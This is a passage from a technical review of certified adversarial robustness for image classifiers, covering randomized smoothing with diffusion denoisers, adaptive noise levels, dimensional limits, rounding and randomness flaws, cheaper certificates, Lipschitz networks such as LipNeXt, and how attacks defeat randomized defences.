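and learns to recover the clean image at many values of a between 0 and 1. Smoothing adds noise without shrinking the image first, so the two forms have to be matched. Multiplying the noisy image by √a gives the right mixture when σ² = (1 − a)/a. Diffusion models use pixel values from −1 to 1, which doubles distances, so σ = 0.5 on the usual scale becomes σ = 1 and a is one half.

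An image generator removes noise in hundreds of small steps, but Carlini and colleagues use the model to estimate the clean image in one step. This is faster, and the classifier is more accurate on the result. They think further steps reduce accuracy because each adds a little new noise, which can only destroy information about the original. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a related problem, in which errors build up over several steps until the denoised image differs substantially from the clean one.

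Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% of ImageNet images at radius 0.5 by combining an existing diffusion model with an existing classifier, without further training. The best earlier result was 57%. The combined system benefited from extra training data that the earlier methods did not use, and its advantage disappeared at large radii. At radius 3.0 it certified 13.1% of images, compared with 20% for Salman and colleagues' method.

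### More noise buys distance and costs accuracy

For a fixed p, doubling σ doubles the radius. A radius of 1.16 requires 99% of the votes at σ = 0.5 but only 88% at σ = 1.0. However, heavier noise also hides more of the picture, which lowers p.

Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, measured this trade-off on ImageNet with Carlini and colleagues' denoised classifier, using 10,000 noisy copies per image and α = 0.001. At σ = 0.5, the classifier certified 64.4% of images at radius 0.5, 52.4% at radius 1.0 and none at 2.0. At σ = 1.0, it certified 24.0% at radius 2.0, but clean accuracy dropped from 74.4% to 56.0%. (Carlini and colleagues' 71.1% is higher than 64.4% because they reported the best of three noise levels, including σ = 0.25, which Sun and colleagues did not use on ImageNet.)

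Certified accuracy is zero at radius 2.0 because of the number of samples, and a better classifier would not change that. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 noisy copies of the input, the largest radius that can be certified is 1.60, even if every copy gets the same label. Certifying a radius of 2.0 would take about 220,000 copies, all with the same label.

Jeong and Shin (2023), in *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, distinguish two ways a smoothed classifier goes wrong. In over-smoothing, the noise removes the information that identifies the class, so the votes scatter. In over-confidence, the denoiser keeps rebuilding the same wrong object, perhaps because of the background, and most votes agree on a mistake. Abstaining when the vote is close catches over-smoothing but misses over-confidence. A certificate doesn't catch over-confidence either, because the theorem proves only that a prediction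 is stable, and a very stable prediction can still be wrong.

### Choosing the noise for each image

Some images stay recognizable under heavy noise and others do not, so using a single σ for all of them is wasteful. Choosing σ separately for each input can break the proof, however, because the proof compares two noise clouds of the same width. Suppose an image gets σ = 1.0 and 99% of the votes, for a radius of 2.33. If an image 0.1 away gets σ = 0.25, the first vote gives no information about the second, and the label may differ. Jeong and Shin note that some earlier schemes of this kind produced invalid certificates.

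Their own method tries the heaviest noise first. If one class wins by a large enough margin, the system returns it. Otherwise, it repeats the test with the next lighter noise. The certified radius is the smaller of two distances: the ordinary radius at the noise level that produced the answer, and the distance within which none of the heavier levels could start returning a different class. Sun and colleagues object that the heaviest noise that gives a confident answer often doesn't give the largest radius.

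Sun and colleagues' alternative, dual randomized smoothing, uses a second network to choose σ from a short list (0.5 and 1.0 for ImageNet). They train it by certifying each training image at every σ on the list, using only 100 noisy copies each time, and recording the radii. The second network is also smoothed, with its own fixed noise, so the ordinary theorem gives a radius within which its choice of σ cannot change. Inside that radius σ is constant, so Salman and colleagues' limit on the score applies as before. The final radius is the smaller of the radius for the choice of σ and the radius for the class.

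Each of the two certificates gets half of the permitted error, so together they fail with probability at most α. Splitting the error barely reduces the radius, which shrinks from 2.2900 to 2.2877 in one example with σ = 1.0 and 100,000 copies. The increase in computation is larger. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds, compared with 14.1 for a fixed σ and 20.2 for Jeong and Shin's method. On ImageNet, preparing the training labels for the second network took about 42 hours on 128 GPUs.

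The table gives Sun and colleagues' ImageNet results as percentages of test images. "Retrained" means they also trained the classifier further on denoised images at the chosen noise levels. For Jeong and Shin's method, they used a diffusion model that had been trained further.

| Method | σ | Clean accuracy | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise | 0.5 | 74.4 | 64.4 | 52.4 | 34.8 | 0.0 |
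| Fixed noise | 1.0 | 56.0 | 47.8 | 37.4 | 29.4 | 24.0 |
| Jeong and Shin | 0.5 or 1.0 | 75.0 | 55.8 | 41.0 | 30.8 | 25.2 |
| Dual smoothing | 0.5 or 1.0 | 67.8 | 54.6 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 15.6 |
| Dual smoothing, retrained | 0.5 or 1.0 | 74.0 | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 |

Sun and colleagues report that dual smoothing outperforms Jeong and Shin's method by 8.6%, 17.1% and 9.1% at radii 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. These are relative gains, equal to 4.8, 7.0 and 2.8 percentage points. At radius 2.0, dual smoothing does worse than that method, by 17.0% to 25.2%.

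Dual smoothing compares less well with fixed noise. A fixed σ of 0.5 beats it at every radius up to 1.5, even though the fixed-noise classifier had no retraining, and a fixed σ of 1.0 beats it at 2.0. If an engineer knows which radius matters, a fixed σ chosen for that radius is therefore the better option. Dual smoothing is useful when one system has to offer some protection at large distances without losing much accuracy on clean images. Even then, Jeong and Shin's method is better than dual smoothing at both ends of the ImageNet table and worse in the middle.

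The theory behind dual smoothing is better supported than the theory behind the earlier schemes with invalid certificates. Sun and colleagues formalized all of the paper's theorems and proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The checked theorems include the rules for combining the two radii and for adding the two error probabilities. The checks don't cover the program that draws the noise and counts the votes.

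## How far does that proof reach, and what would a proof without noise give?

Smoothing guarantees that a prediction survives every change smaller than a certain L2 distance. Many tests of image defences instead limit the L-infinity distance, which lets the attacker shift every value in the image by a small amount. The guarantee for a large photograph is very weak against such attacks.

### Why the guarantee shrinks in large images

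Suppose an image has D values and the attacker may change each by at most e. The largest possible L2 distance is e√D, reached when every value changes by e. An L2 radius of R therefore guarantees an L-infinity radius of R/√D.

A 224-by-224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, and the square root of that is about 388. An L2 radius of 1.0 therefore covers changes of up to 1/388 ≈ 0.0026 in every value at once, or about 0.66/255, which is less than one brightness level. Researchers commonly test ImageNet defences against changes of 4/255. On a CIFAR-10 image, which has only 3,072 values, the same L2 radius would cover 4.6/255.

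Certifying an ImageNet classifier this way against changes of up to 4/255 in each pixel value requires an L2 radius of about 6.1. Even if 100,000 noisy copies of an image all received the same label, the standard deviation of the noise, σ, would have to be about 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. Sun and colleagues' denoised classifier lost 18 percentage points of clean accuracy when σ rose from 0.5 to 1.0, which is still well below 1.6.

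Three papers from 2020 suggest that noise of another shape can do little better than Gaussian noise for L-infinity, even though Gaussian noise spreads equally in all directions and so suits the L2 distance. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) considers a classifier that adds up all D input values and answers A if the total is below a threshold. Independent noise with standard deviation σ in each value gives the total a standard deviation of σ√D. An attacker who raises every value by e raises the total by eD. The attack therefore shifts the total by more than the noise typically does once e exceeds about σ/√D, whatever the shape of the noise.

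If an ImageNet classifier gives 99% of its votes to the leading class and 1% to the runner-up under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5, the certified L-infinity radius is 0.76/255. Their bound implies that no independent, symmetric noise of the same strength can guarantee more than about 2.3/255 from those vote shares.

In *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) dropped the assumption that the noise is independent from value to value. They proved that if noise can guarantee a fixed L-infinity radius for every possible classifier, its variance must grow in proportion to D in at least 99% of the values. They conclude that smoothing can do almost no better than dividing the L2 radius by √D.

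Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* that heavy noise doesn't by itself prove that accuracy must collapse. Their own theorem limits certified accuracy directly, even when the noise changes from one input to the next, but it assumes that the certificate uses only the vote shares. A method that also used information about the network's internals could avoid the limit, but it would lose smoothing's main convenience, which is that it works with any classifier.

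The same papers give a rule for the Lm distance, which is the m-th root of the sum of the m-th powers of the changes. For any m above 2, the certified radius shrinks in proportion to 1/D^(1/2 − 1/m). At m = 2 the exponent is zero, so the L2 radius doesn't depend on D. The L1 radius doesn't have to shrink with D either, because the L1 distance, the plain sum of the changes, is never smaller than the L2 distance. Using uniform noise, Yang and colleagues certified 55% of ImageNet images at an L1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at 4.0.

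### What a certificate promises

Even within its L2 radius, the certificate applies to the exact majority vote, which the running program can only estimate. The chance of error per image is usually limited to 0.1%, so a service that certified a million images should expect at most 1,000 overstated radii.

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) argue in *LipNeXt* that even a 0.1% error rate makes smoothing unsuitable where security is critical, and that reducing it takes far more noisy copies. The second claim is overstated. Doubling the number of copies n allows the permitted chance of error α to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million without changing α^(1/n), the lower bound for a unanimous vote. If n stays at 10,000 instead, the same cut in α lowers the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 only from 1.60 to 1.50. The error rate never reaches zero, but an engineer can make it negligible by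 doubling the copies or accepting a slightly smaller radius.

The restriction to small changes matters more. Brightening every value in an ImageNet photograph by 1% of the full range moves the image an L2 distance of 3.9, well outside a radius of 1.0. Rotating the image slightly or shifting it sideways usually moves it further.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that for these and other reasons certified robustness does not yet amount to security. They mainly argue that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different label, and that an already attacked image can have one too. In their example, a classifier that gives the same class 75% of the votes on every input is useless, yet all its predictions get certificates. They add that a published radius helps attackers by showing which nearby changes are not worth trying, and they recommend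 showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

Mangal, Leino and colleagues had already given the best answer to the central point in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023). Suppose a system accepts an image only if its certified radius is at least 0.5. If an attacker moves a clean image by 0.4 and the system accepts the result, the clean image lies within the certified radius of the altered one, so both have the same label and the attack fails. The system doesn't need to detect the attack. If the attack did change the label, the altered image's certified radius can be at most 0.4, so the system rejects it.

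Cullen and colleagues accept this for an attacker who is known to stay within the certified distance, so the disagreement is about whether anything keeps the attacker within it. If the attacker moves the image by 0.9, it may well pass the check with the wrong label. For photographs uploaded by strangers, nothing enforces the limit except perhaps the attacker's wish to keep the change invisible, and on ImageNet many invisible changes are larger than the usual radii.

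Certificates can also help a developer choose between two models, and this objection applies less to that use. Mangal and colleagues prove that certified accuracy on clean test data is a lower bound on accuracy under every attack within the budget, provided the correct label doesn't change over such distances. Robust accuracy measured with known attacks gives no such bound, since a stronger attack may appear later. The bound is valuable for comparing models whether or not real attackers stay within the budget.

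Cullen and colleagues agree in principle that partial protection is better than none, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users neglect other precautions, which they call security theatre. They support this prediction by analogy with data privacy. Their concern is a good reason to state the distance measure and the radius beside every certificate, but a weaker reason to do without certificates.

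### Rounding and random numbers

The theorem treats inputs and noise as exact real numbers, but computers round them. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetics* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) showed that rounding can make a certificate false. In one example, smoothing certifies a radius of 1.26 around a point even though an input with a different label lies 0.8 away.

A simplified computer that keeps three significant digits shows how this can happen. Adding a noise draw of 0.0123 to the input 0 gives exactly 0.0123. The closest result from the input 1 is 0.012, from a draw of −0.988, because this machine stores numbers between 0.1 and 1 to only three decimal places. A result with a fourth decimal place can't have come from the input 1, so a classifier could use the last digits to recognize the original input despite the noise. The proof relies on the two noise clouds overlapping,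 but after rounding they can consist of largely different numbers.

The remedy is to draw the noise so that the noisy inputs fall on the same grid of numbers whatever the input was, with exactly known probabilities. Voráček and Hein report that this is about as fast as the usual method and gives matching certificates for the ordinary image classifiers they tested, so rounding has probably not inflated published results by much. Still, a certificate that ignores rounding is not strictly a proof, and it could be wrong for a base classifier built to exploit rounding.

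Rounding in the classifier or in the calculation of the radius causes a separate problem, which also affects certificates without noise. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2024), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched near the edges of certified regions for inputs where a tiny arithmetic error changes the label. They found such inputs inside the regions, for both linear classifiers and neural networks. Their remedy is interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each calculation and rounds the lower one down and the upper one up, so that the computed radius can't exceed the true one.

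Smoothing also depends on the random number generator. Dahiya, Shumailov and Anderson showed in *Machine Learning Needs Better Randomness Standards* (2024) that an attacker who tampers with the noise can make a model seem far more or far less robust than it is. One of their tampered generators passed the statistical tests that NIST recommends.

The simplest case shows why this works. Suppose the program requests noise with σ = 0.5, but the generator secretly supplies noise with σ = 0.25. The lighter noise leaves the picture clearer, so the base classifier votes more consistently. If 99% of the votes agree, the program reports a radius of 1.16 when the correct value is 0.58. Dahiya and colleagues call for randomness standards and tests designed for machine learning. In general, the generator needs the same protection as the model, because the certificate's validity depends on the noise.

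### The cost, and three cheaper certificates

A system that checks the radius of every incoming image must repeat the noisy passes for each one. Sun and colleagues' fixed-noise classifier needed 10,000 passes and about 14 seconds for one CIFAR-10 image on one RTX 4090 graphics card. A camera taking 30 pictures a second would need more than 400 such cards, even if its pictures were as tiny as CIFAR-10's. The passes are independent, so extra hardware shortens the wait, but it doesn't reduce the total computation.

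The computing time also limits research. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues calculate in *RRISE* (2026) that certifying all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Cohen and colleagues' procedure would take more than 1,500 hours on one graphics card. Most studies therefore certify at most 1,000 images. With that many, a certified accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about three percentage points, as large as some of the improvements that papers report.

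The program can save work and keep the guarantee for every input by checking the votes as they come in and stopping once there are enough to decide the result. An ordinary confidence bound isn't valid if the decision to stop depends on the results, so this method needs a confidence sequence, a bound that holds at every stopping time. In a comparison by Lin and colleagues, a method of this type cut the time for an ImageNet photograph from 123.5 seconds to 24.9, while certified accuracy at radius 1.0 fell only from 34.6% to 34.2%.

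Three proposals from 2026 save much more, but none of them keeps the guarantee for the individual input.

The confidence interval in the Laplace-bridged method of Lin and colleagues does not account for the error of its linear approximation, and their results suggest this error is very large. With σ = 0.5 and CIFAR-10 classifiers trained without noise, ordinary smoothing gave a correct, certified answer on 8.4% of images, and the Laplace method did so on 85.4%. On ImageNet the figures were 0.4% and 67.0%.

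Ordinary smoothing counts the network's actual votes, 100,000 for each image. If both results describe the same network, as the set-up implies, the fast method finds a majority for the correct class on at least 77% of the CIFAR-10 images where the real votes show none. This isn't surprising, because a linear approximation is accurate only for small changes, and the noise typically moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 28. The theorem also doesn't cover the approximate classifier, because it compares two noise distributions passing through one fixed function, and the linear function is different at every input. The method's radius is therefore unproven, though it may be a useful score for ranking inputs.

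Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the result of the noisy vote from an image without noise. Its predictions may be too high, so they test it on a separate set of images whose votes they have counted, and choose a safety margin to subtract from all later predictions. If the surrogate predicts that the winning class will get 95% of the votes and the margin is 10 points, they calculate the radius from 85%. At σ = 0.5, this lowers the radius from 0.82 to 0.52.

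With one pass in place of 10,000, the surrogate stayed within 0.84 points of ordinary smoothing on four image collections, measured by the share of images that were correct and had any positive radius. The preparation pays for itself after roughly 50,000 to 100,000 images. However, the main results allow a failure rate of 25%. (The ordinary smoothing in that comparison had the same allowance.)

The two methods also fail in different ways. In ordinary smoothing, the chance of error comes from the noise draws, so each image has its own small risk, and a second run with more copies will usually correct an error. The surrogate's guarantee is an average over images. The surrogate may overstate the radius for up to a quarter of them, and running it again doesn't help because it always gives the same answer for the same image.

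The surrogate's guarantee also requires new images to come from the same source as the ones used to set the margin. An image that an attacker has altered doesn't, and it could fool the surrogate, which is an ordinary network. The certificate therefore holds, on average, for clean images that someone might attack later. It doesn't support the check that Mangal and colleagues describe, in which the system receives an image that may already have been altered.

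Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, solve this second problem but not the first. Their method, ProxC, adds noise to the image once, runs the network, and approves the image if the predicted class scores above a threshold. Choosing the label still takes a vote of 50 noisy copies, so the total is 51 passes, compared with 2,000 for the full procedure. They guarantee that on average at most 5% of inputs are false approvals, in which the attacker has changed the label and the system still approves the image. This holds even if the attacker alters every image by any amount within the radius.

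To set the threshold, they run the full certificate on a few hundred clean images and count how often the cheap test approves an image that the certificate doesn't cover. The smoothing theorem limits how far an attacker can raise that rate. For the rate to stay below 5% under an attack of size r, it must be below Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − r/σ) on clean images. The table gives this limit for σ = 0.5 beside the results for an ImageNet classifier trained with noise.

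| Radius | Limit on clean false approvals | Measured rate | Certified accuracy, ProxC | Certified accuracy, full smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.5% | 56.1% |
| 0.25 | 1.6% | 1.3% | 41.7% | 53.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.41% | 0.26% | 28.0% | 47.6% |
| 0.75 | 0.08% | none | none | 41.1% |

The allowed failure rate falls so fast as the radius grows that 500 calibration images are soon too few. As a precaution, the method's formula always adds one failure to the count, and one failure in 500 is 0.2%, more than the 0.08% allowed at radius 0.75. That is probably why the method certifies nothing at that radius. A version that needs more computation, with up to 20,000 noisy copies of each calibration image, does reach radius 0.75 with a larger model.

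The 5% is also a share of all inputs, including those the system doesn't approve. At radius 0.5 the system approves only 29% of images, so the guarantee alone would allow about one approval in six to be wrong, though the measured rate was far lower. Zargarbashi and colleagues warn that the error rate can exceed 5% for particular classes. They also assume that the attacker doesn't choose which clean images arrive, but a spammer who can choose the starting image could pick one for which the low-compute test fails.

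They suggest using the method to audit large collections of data or to decide which inputs need the full certificate. In the second use, the full procedure runs only on images that the quick test rejects. This raised the share of approved images to 72%, compared with 70% for smoothing alone, and took 829 passes per image instead of 2,000. Images approved by the quick test still have only the average guarantee. An engineer who needs a guarantee for each input would have to run the full procedure on those images too, which would eliminate the reduction in passes.

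### Counting every possible draw

Sampling error disappears if the noise has only a limited number of possible values and the program tries them all. Levine and Feizi developed this approach, known as derandomized smoothing.

Their first version, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), deals with an attacker who can paint anything inside a small square. The program hides all of the image except a narrow band of columns, classifies what is left, and counts the result as one vote. It repeats this for every position of the band. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 columns and so 32 positions, if bands may wrap around the edge. With a band 4 columns wide, a patch 5 columns wide can touch at most 8 of them. The attacker can move at most 8 votes from the leading class to a rival, so a lead of more than 16 votes is safe. Because the program classifies all 32 positions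 instead of a random sample, the certificate has no chance of sampling error.

The second version, *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for ℓ1 Certified Robustness* (2021), covers the L1 distance. The program divides the scale into intervals of width w, starting from a random offset, and replaces each value with the middle of its interval instead of adding noise to it. If the attacker changes one value by t, the chance that the value lands in a different interval is at most t/w. Summed over all the values, the chance that at least one lands in a different interval is at most the L1 distance divided by w. A class with a share p of the votes therefore keeps its majority for any L1 change smaller than w(p − ½).

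That argument only adds up probabilities, so the offsets of different values don't have to be independent. All values can share one offset, or have offsets in a fixed relation to one another. Stored images have 256 brightness levels, so if w is twice the full range, there are only 510 different offsets. The program tries them all and computes p exactly. If a class gets 90% of the votes, the L1 radius is 0.8.

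This shortcut doesn't work for Gaussian smoothing, because its proof requires an independent draw for every value. Even with two possible draws per value, an ImageNet photograph would have 2^150,528 combinations of draws. Derandomized smoothing works well for patches and L1 changes, but it therefore doesn't replace the L2 certificate.

### Building the limit into the network

A deterministic L2 certificate has to come from the network itself. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the steepest slope it has anywhere. Suppose the function from a network's input to its class scores has Lipschitz constant 1. If the input moves by r, in the worst case the leading score falls by r/√2 and a rival's rises by r/√2, so the lead shrinks by at most √2·r. With a lead of 1.5, the label stays the same for any change smaller than 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06. One pass through the network gives both the label and the certified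 radius.

The network's constant is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of its layers gives a valid upper limit, but usually a very loose one. If each of 32 layers has a constant of 1.1, the product is about 21, so the certified radius is about 21 times smaller than it would be with a constant of 1, even if the network's true constant is much lower than 21.

Hu and colleagues built LipNeXt so that no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, and most layers preserve it exactly. Its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they only rotate or reflect. The network shifts some of its channels by one position to combine information from neighbouring parts of the image. Hu and colleagues prove that, among filters that treat each channel separately and wrap around at the edges, only such shifts (with or without a change of sign) preserve all distances. The nonlinear step takes the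 absolute value of three quarters of the channels, which can't increase a distance.

Training would normally push the matrices away from orthogonality, so LipNeXt multiplies each matrix by a small rotation at every step. Computing the rotation exactly would be slow, so Hu and colleagues approximate it with the first few terms of a series and replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the data. This reduced computation enough to train networks with one and two billion weights. Earlier networks of this kind mostly had fewer than 100 million on ImageNet.

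The larger LipNeXt has a clean accuracy of 41.0% on ImageNet. Its certified accuracy at radius 1.0 is 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the best earlier Lipschitz network in the paper's comparison. The table compares LipNeXt with smoothing, with accuracies in percent.

| System | Radius | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Passes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, ResNet-50 trained with noise (Zargarbashi and colleagues) | 0.14 | 60.0 | 56.1 | 2,000 |
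| LipNeXt, trained for this radius | 0.14 | 57.0 | 41.2 | 1 |
| Smoothing, network trained with noise (Lin and colleagues) | 1.0 | 56.5 | 34.6 | 100,000 |
| Smoothing, denoiser and pretrained classifier (Sun and colleagues) | 1.0 | 74.4 | 52.4 | 10,000 |
| LipNeXt, trained for this radius | 1.0 | 41.0 | 22.4 | 1 |

With the denoised classifier, smoothing certifies more than twice as many images as LipNeXt at radius 1.0. The comparison is uneven because the denoised system uses networks trained on extra images, while LipNeXt was trained only on ImageNet.

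Pretraining can't be the whole explanation. The ResNet-50 at radius 0.14 was also trained on ImageNet alone and is roughly 80 times smaller than LipNeXt. The two have similar clean accuracy, but smoothing certifies 15 points more. A likely reason is that a Lipschitz network's output has to change slowly everywhere, while smoothing lets the base classifier's output change sharply and makes only its average change slowly.

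The gap may narrow, because LipNeXt was still improving with size. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, making its layers four times as wide raised certified accuracy at radius 1.0 from 22.9% to 30.0%. On CIFAR-10, without extra training images, it already reaches 58.8% certified accuracy at radius 0.28, compared with 51.8% at radius 0.25 for the noise-trained smoothing in Lin and colleagues' comparison. However, that smoothing used σ = 0.5, and less noise would have suited such a small radius better.

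For an engineer, the practical differences may matter more than the scores. LipNeXt gives the same answer every time, has no sampling error, and returns a certificate with every prediction without extra computation. But the engineer has to build and train the network for the purpose, whereas smoothing works with an existing classifier, even one available only through an online service. LipNeXt also still has the rounding problem, because its certificate assumes that its matrices are exactly orthogonal. A proof about the running program would have to allow for their small deviations from orthogonality.

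LipNeXt doesn't solve the problem of large images either, because its radius is also an L2 distance. On ImageNet, a radius of 1.0 again guarantees only 0.66/255 in L-infinity terms. The 2020 theorems don't apply to deterministic methods, and some deterministic methods certify robustness to L-infinity changes directly by passing a range of possible values through each layer. However, Cullen and colleagues note that such methods take too much time and memory for complex networks or inputs with very many values.

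## Does randomness at run time stop an attacker?

Most random defences have no certificate, only a reported robust accuracy, and many stopped scoring well once someone attacked them competently.

### A coin toss between two classifiers

Suppose a defender has two classifiers, f₁ and f₂, that both correctly label an image as class A. One small change to the image makes f₁ label it B, and a different one makes f₂ label it B, but no permitted change fools both. If the defender always uses f₁, the attacker succeeds every time. If the defender instead picks a classifier by coin toss for each query, the attacker has to choose a change before the toss and succeeds half the time. This helps against a single try, but an attacker who can send the altered image ten times succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or 99.9%.

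Pinot and colleagues treat the contest as a zero-sum game, in which the attacker gains whatever the defender loses. They prove that the game has no equilibrium if neither side randomizes, meaning that one side can always do better by changing its strategy. The proof assumes a small penalty for altering inputs, so the attacker alters only those close enough to the boundary between the classes to be pushed across it. This leaves a strip beside the boundary with no inputs of the class that the classifier assigns there. The defender would do better by relabelling the strip, but that moves the boundary and gives the attacker a new best response.

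Pinot and colleagues also prove that some random mixture of classifiers beats any given deterministic one against this attacker. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* lets the attacker randomize too, and shows that the game then has approximate equilibria. On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues' mixture kept 55% accuracy under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. However, *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* notes that later work found such mixtures more vulnerable than their designers had claimed.

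A deterministic classifier is a special case of a random one, as *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021) points out, so the best random classifier can't be worse than the best deterministic one. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues showed that with two classes it can't be better either. Let p(x) be the probability that the random classifier answers B. For each threshold t between 0 and 1, define a deterministic classifier that answers B whenever p(x) is above t. On an example of class A, the attacker's best chance against the random classifier is the largest p(x + δ) over all permitted changes δ. The attacker can beat a threshold classifier exactly when this largest value is above t, so the share of thresholds the attacker can beat equals that value. A matching argument covers class B. The random classifier's adversarial risk is therefore the average of the threshold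 classifiers' risks, so at least one threshold classifier has a risk no higher than the random classifier's.

In the coin-toss example, a threshold above one half means answering B only if both classifiers do. This rule is never wrong on images of class A, but if images of class B are just as easy to attack, it is always wrong on those. With equal numbers of each class, it is wrong half the time, like the coin. If 60% of the images belong to class A, it is wrong only 40% of the time.

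Flipping a coin therefore helps a defender who must use either f₁ or f₂, but not one who can combine their answers. Suppose there are three classifiers and an attacker can fool only one at a time. A majority vote is then always right, while a random choice is wrong a third of the time.

### How attackers average the noise away

Many early defences altered each image at random before classifying it, for instance by rescaling it. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several of these defences in 2018 by averaging the gradient over many random alterations, which largely cancels the effects specific to any one of them. Some designers responded by adding more randomness. One such defence, BaRT, used 25 kinds of random transformation and went unbroken for three years until Sitawarin and colleagues broke it.

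Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether the attackers had needed averaging. They attacked five previously broken defences again, without averaging and with no more gradient computations than before. Ordinary PGD succeeded on 96–100% of images. Against random rescaling, it needed 200 gradient computations per image, compared with the 30,000 used in the original attack.

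Ordinary PGD works here because each step uses a fresh random draw, so many small steps together average over the draws. In a simple test, Gao and colleagues rotated each image by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way and allowed the attacker 50 gradient computations. The attack succeeded on every image, both with ten steps of five draws each and with fifty steps of one draw each.

Averaging begins to help the attacker when the noise is heavy. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.5 and a vote of 500 noisy copies, an attacker aiming for a particular wrong class succeeded on 40.3% of images with 100 steps that each averaged ten draws, and on 34.8% with 1,000 steps of one draw each. Both rates are well below 100%, so heavy noise does hinder the attacker, but it also makes the images harder for the network to recognize.

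### Why protection fades as the network learns the noise

Defenders usually restore accuracy by training the network on images with the same noise. Gao and colleagues argue that this removes much of the protection, and they illustrate it with an example in which each input is a single number. The inputs come from two classes that follow Gaussian distributions with standard deviation 1, centred on +1 and −1, and the classifier predicts the class from the input's sign. The attacker can shift an input by up to ε. The defence adds Gaussian noise with mean 1 and standard deviation σ, and a retrained classifier subtracts 1 to correct for the mean. The table applies their formulas with ε = 0.5 and σ = 1.

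| Classifier | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct answers that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, with a large vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

In this example the noise never protected anything, because the noisy classifiers give fewer correct answers under attack than the classifier without noise. They score well in the last column, which is how Gao and colleagues measure robustness, because they get more inputs wrong before the attack and the measure leaves those inputs out. The apparent benefit shrinks as the classifier adapts, and the vote removes it completely.

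Experiments with real networks showed the same pattern. Gao and colleagues applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Further training on transformed images raised accuracy above 90%, and the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%. With Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 or more, attacks aimed at a chosen class almost never worked before this training but worked far more often after it.

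These results don't contradict smoothing certificates, even though the certificates also depend on networks that have learned the noise. The attacks could change every value by up to 8/255, which on large images goes far beyond the usual certified radii.

### What survives when the noise is fixed

If the randomness itself protects a system, using the same noise for every prediction should make the system easier to attack. Lucas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with three defences. They made a deterministic version of each by resetting the random seed before every prediction, and attacked both versions with PGD.

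For randomized smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included predictions on about five noisy copies of the image, far fewer than the usual 100. Lucas and colleagues conclude that the benefit comes from combining predictions on several images near the original.

Another defence uses an energy-based model, a classifier that can also score how typical an input looks. It adds noise to the image and then nudges it towards looking more typical. The fixed and random versions were almost identical, even with only one noisy copy.

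The third was DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues proposed in 2022. Like Carlini and colleagues' smoothing, it combines noise, a diffusion model and an ordinary classifier, but it removes the noise in many small steps. Researchers call this purification. Here varying the noise did make a difference. Accuracy under attack was 67% with one fixed noise pattern, 83% with two used alternately, and 88% with fresh noise each time. Three patterns in rotation did as well as fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues emphasize that the fixed version kept 76% of the original's robustness, and they credit most of the protection to the denoising.

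Fixing the noise makes testing easier, because an evaluator can map a deterministic classifier's errors by brute force, without gradients. Lucas and colleagues pick one to six random directions around an image, check every point on a grid within the small slice those directions span, and then run PGD inside the same slice. If the grid search finds errors that PGD misses, the defence is probably masking its gradients.

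They tried the method on k-Winners-Take-All, a deterministic defence that earlier attacks had shown to rely on gradient masking. Each figure in the table is the share of vulnerable images that a method found, out of all those found by at least one method.

| Search method | Undefended network | k-Winners-Take-All |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 98% | 95% |
| Random points | 99% | 88% |
| PGD, one start | 92% | 63% |
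| PGD, 20 starts | 100% | 91% |

The grid can expose masking but can't show that a network is robust, because it can cover only a few directions. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, and even a coarse grid with nine points along each of six directions has 531,441 points.

Fixing the noise also invalidates the smoothing certificate, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge. The certificate's confidence bound requires the noise to be sampled independently of the input, but an attacker who knows the stored noise can choose the input based on it. Knowing the noise barely helped a PGD attack when the prediction was a vote over five or more noisy copies, but this is weak evidence that other attacks would fail too.

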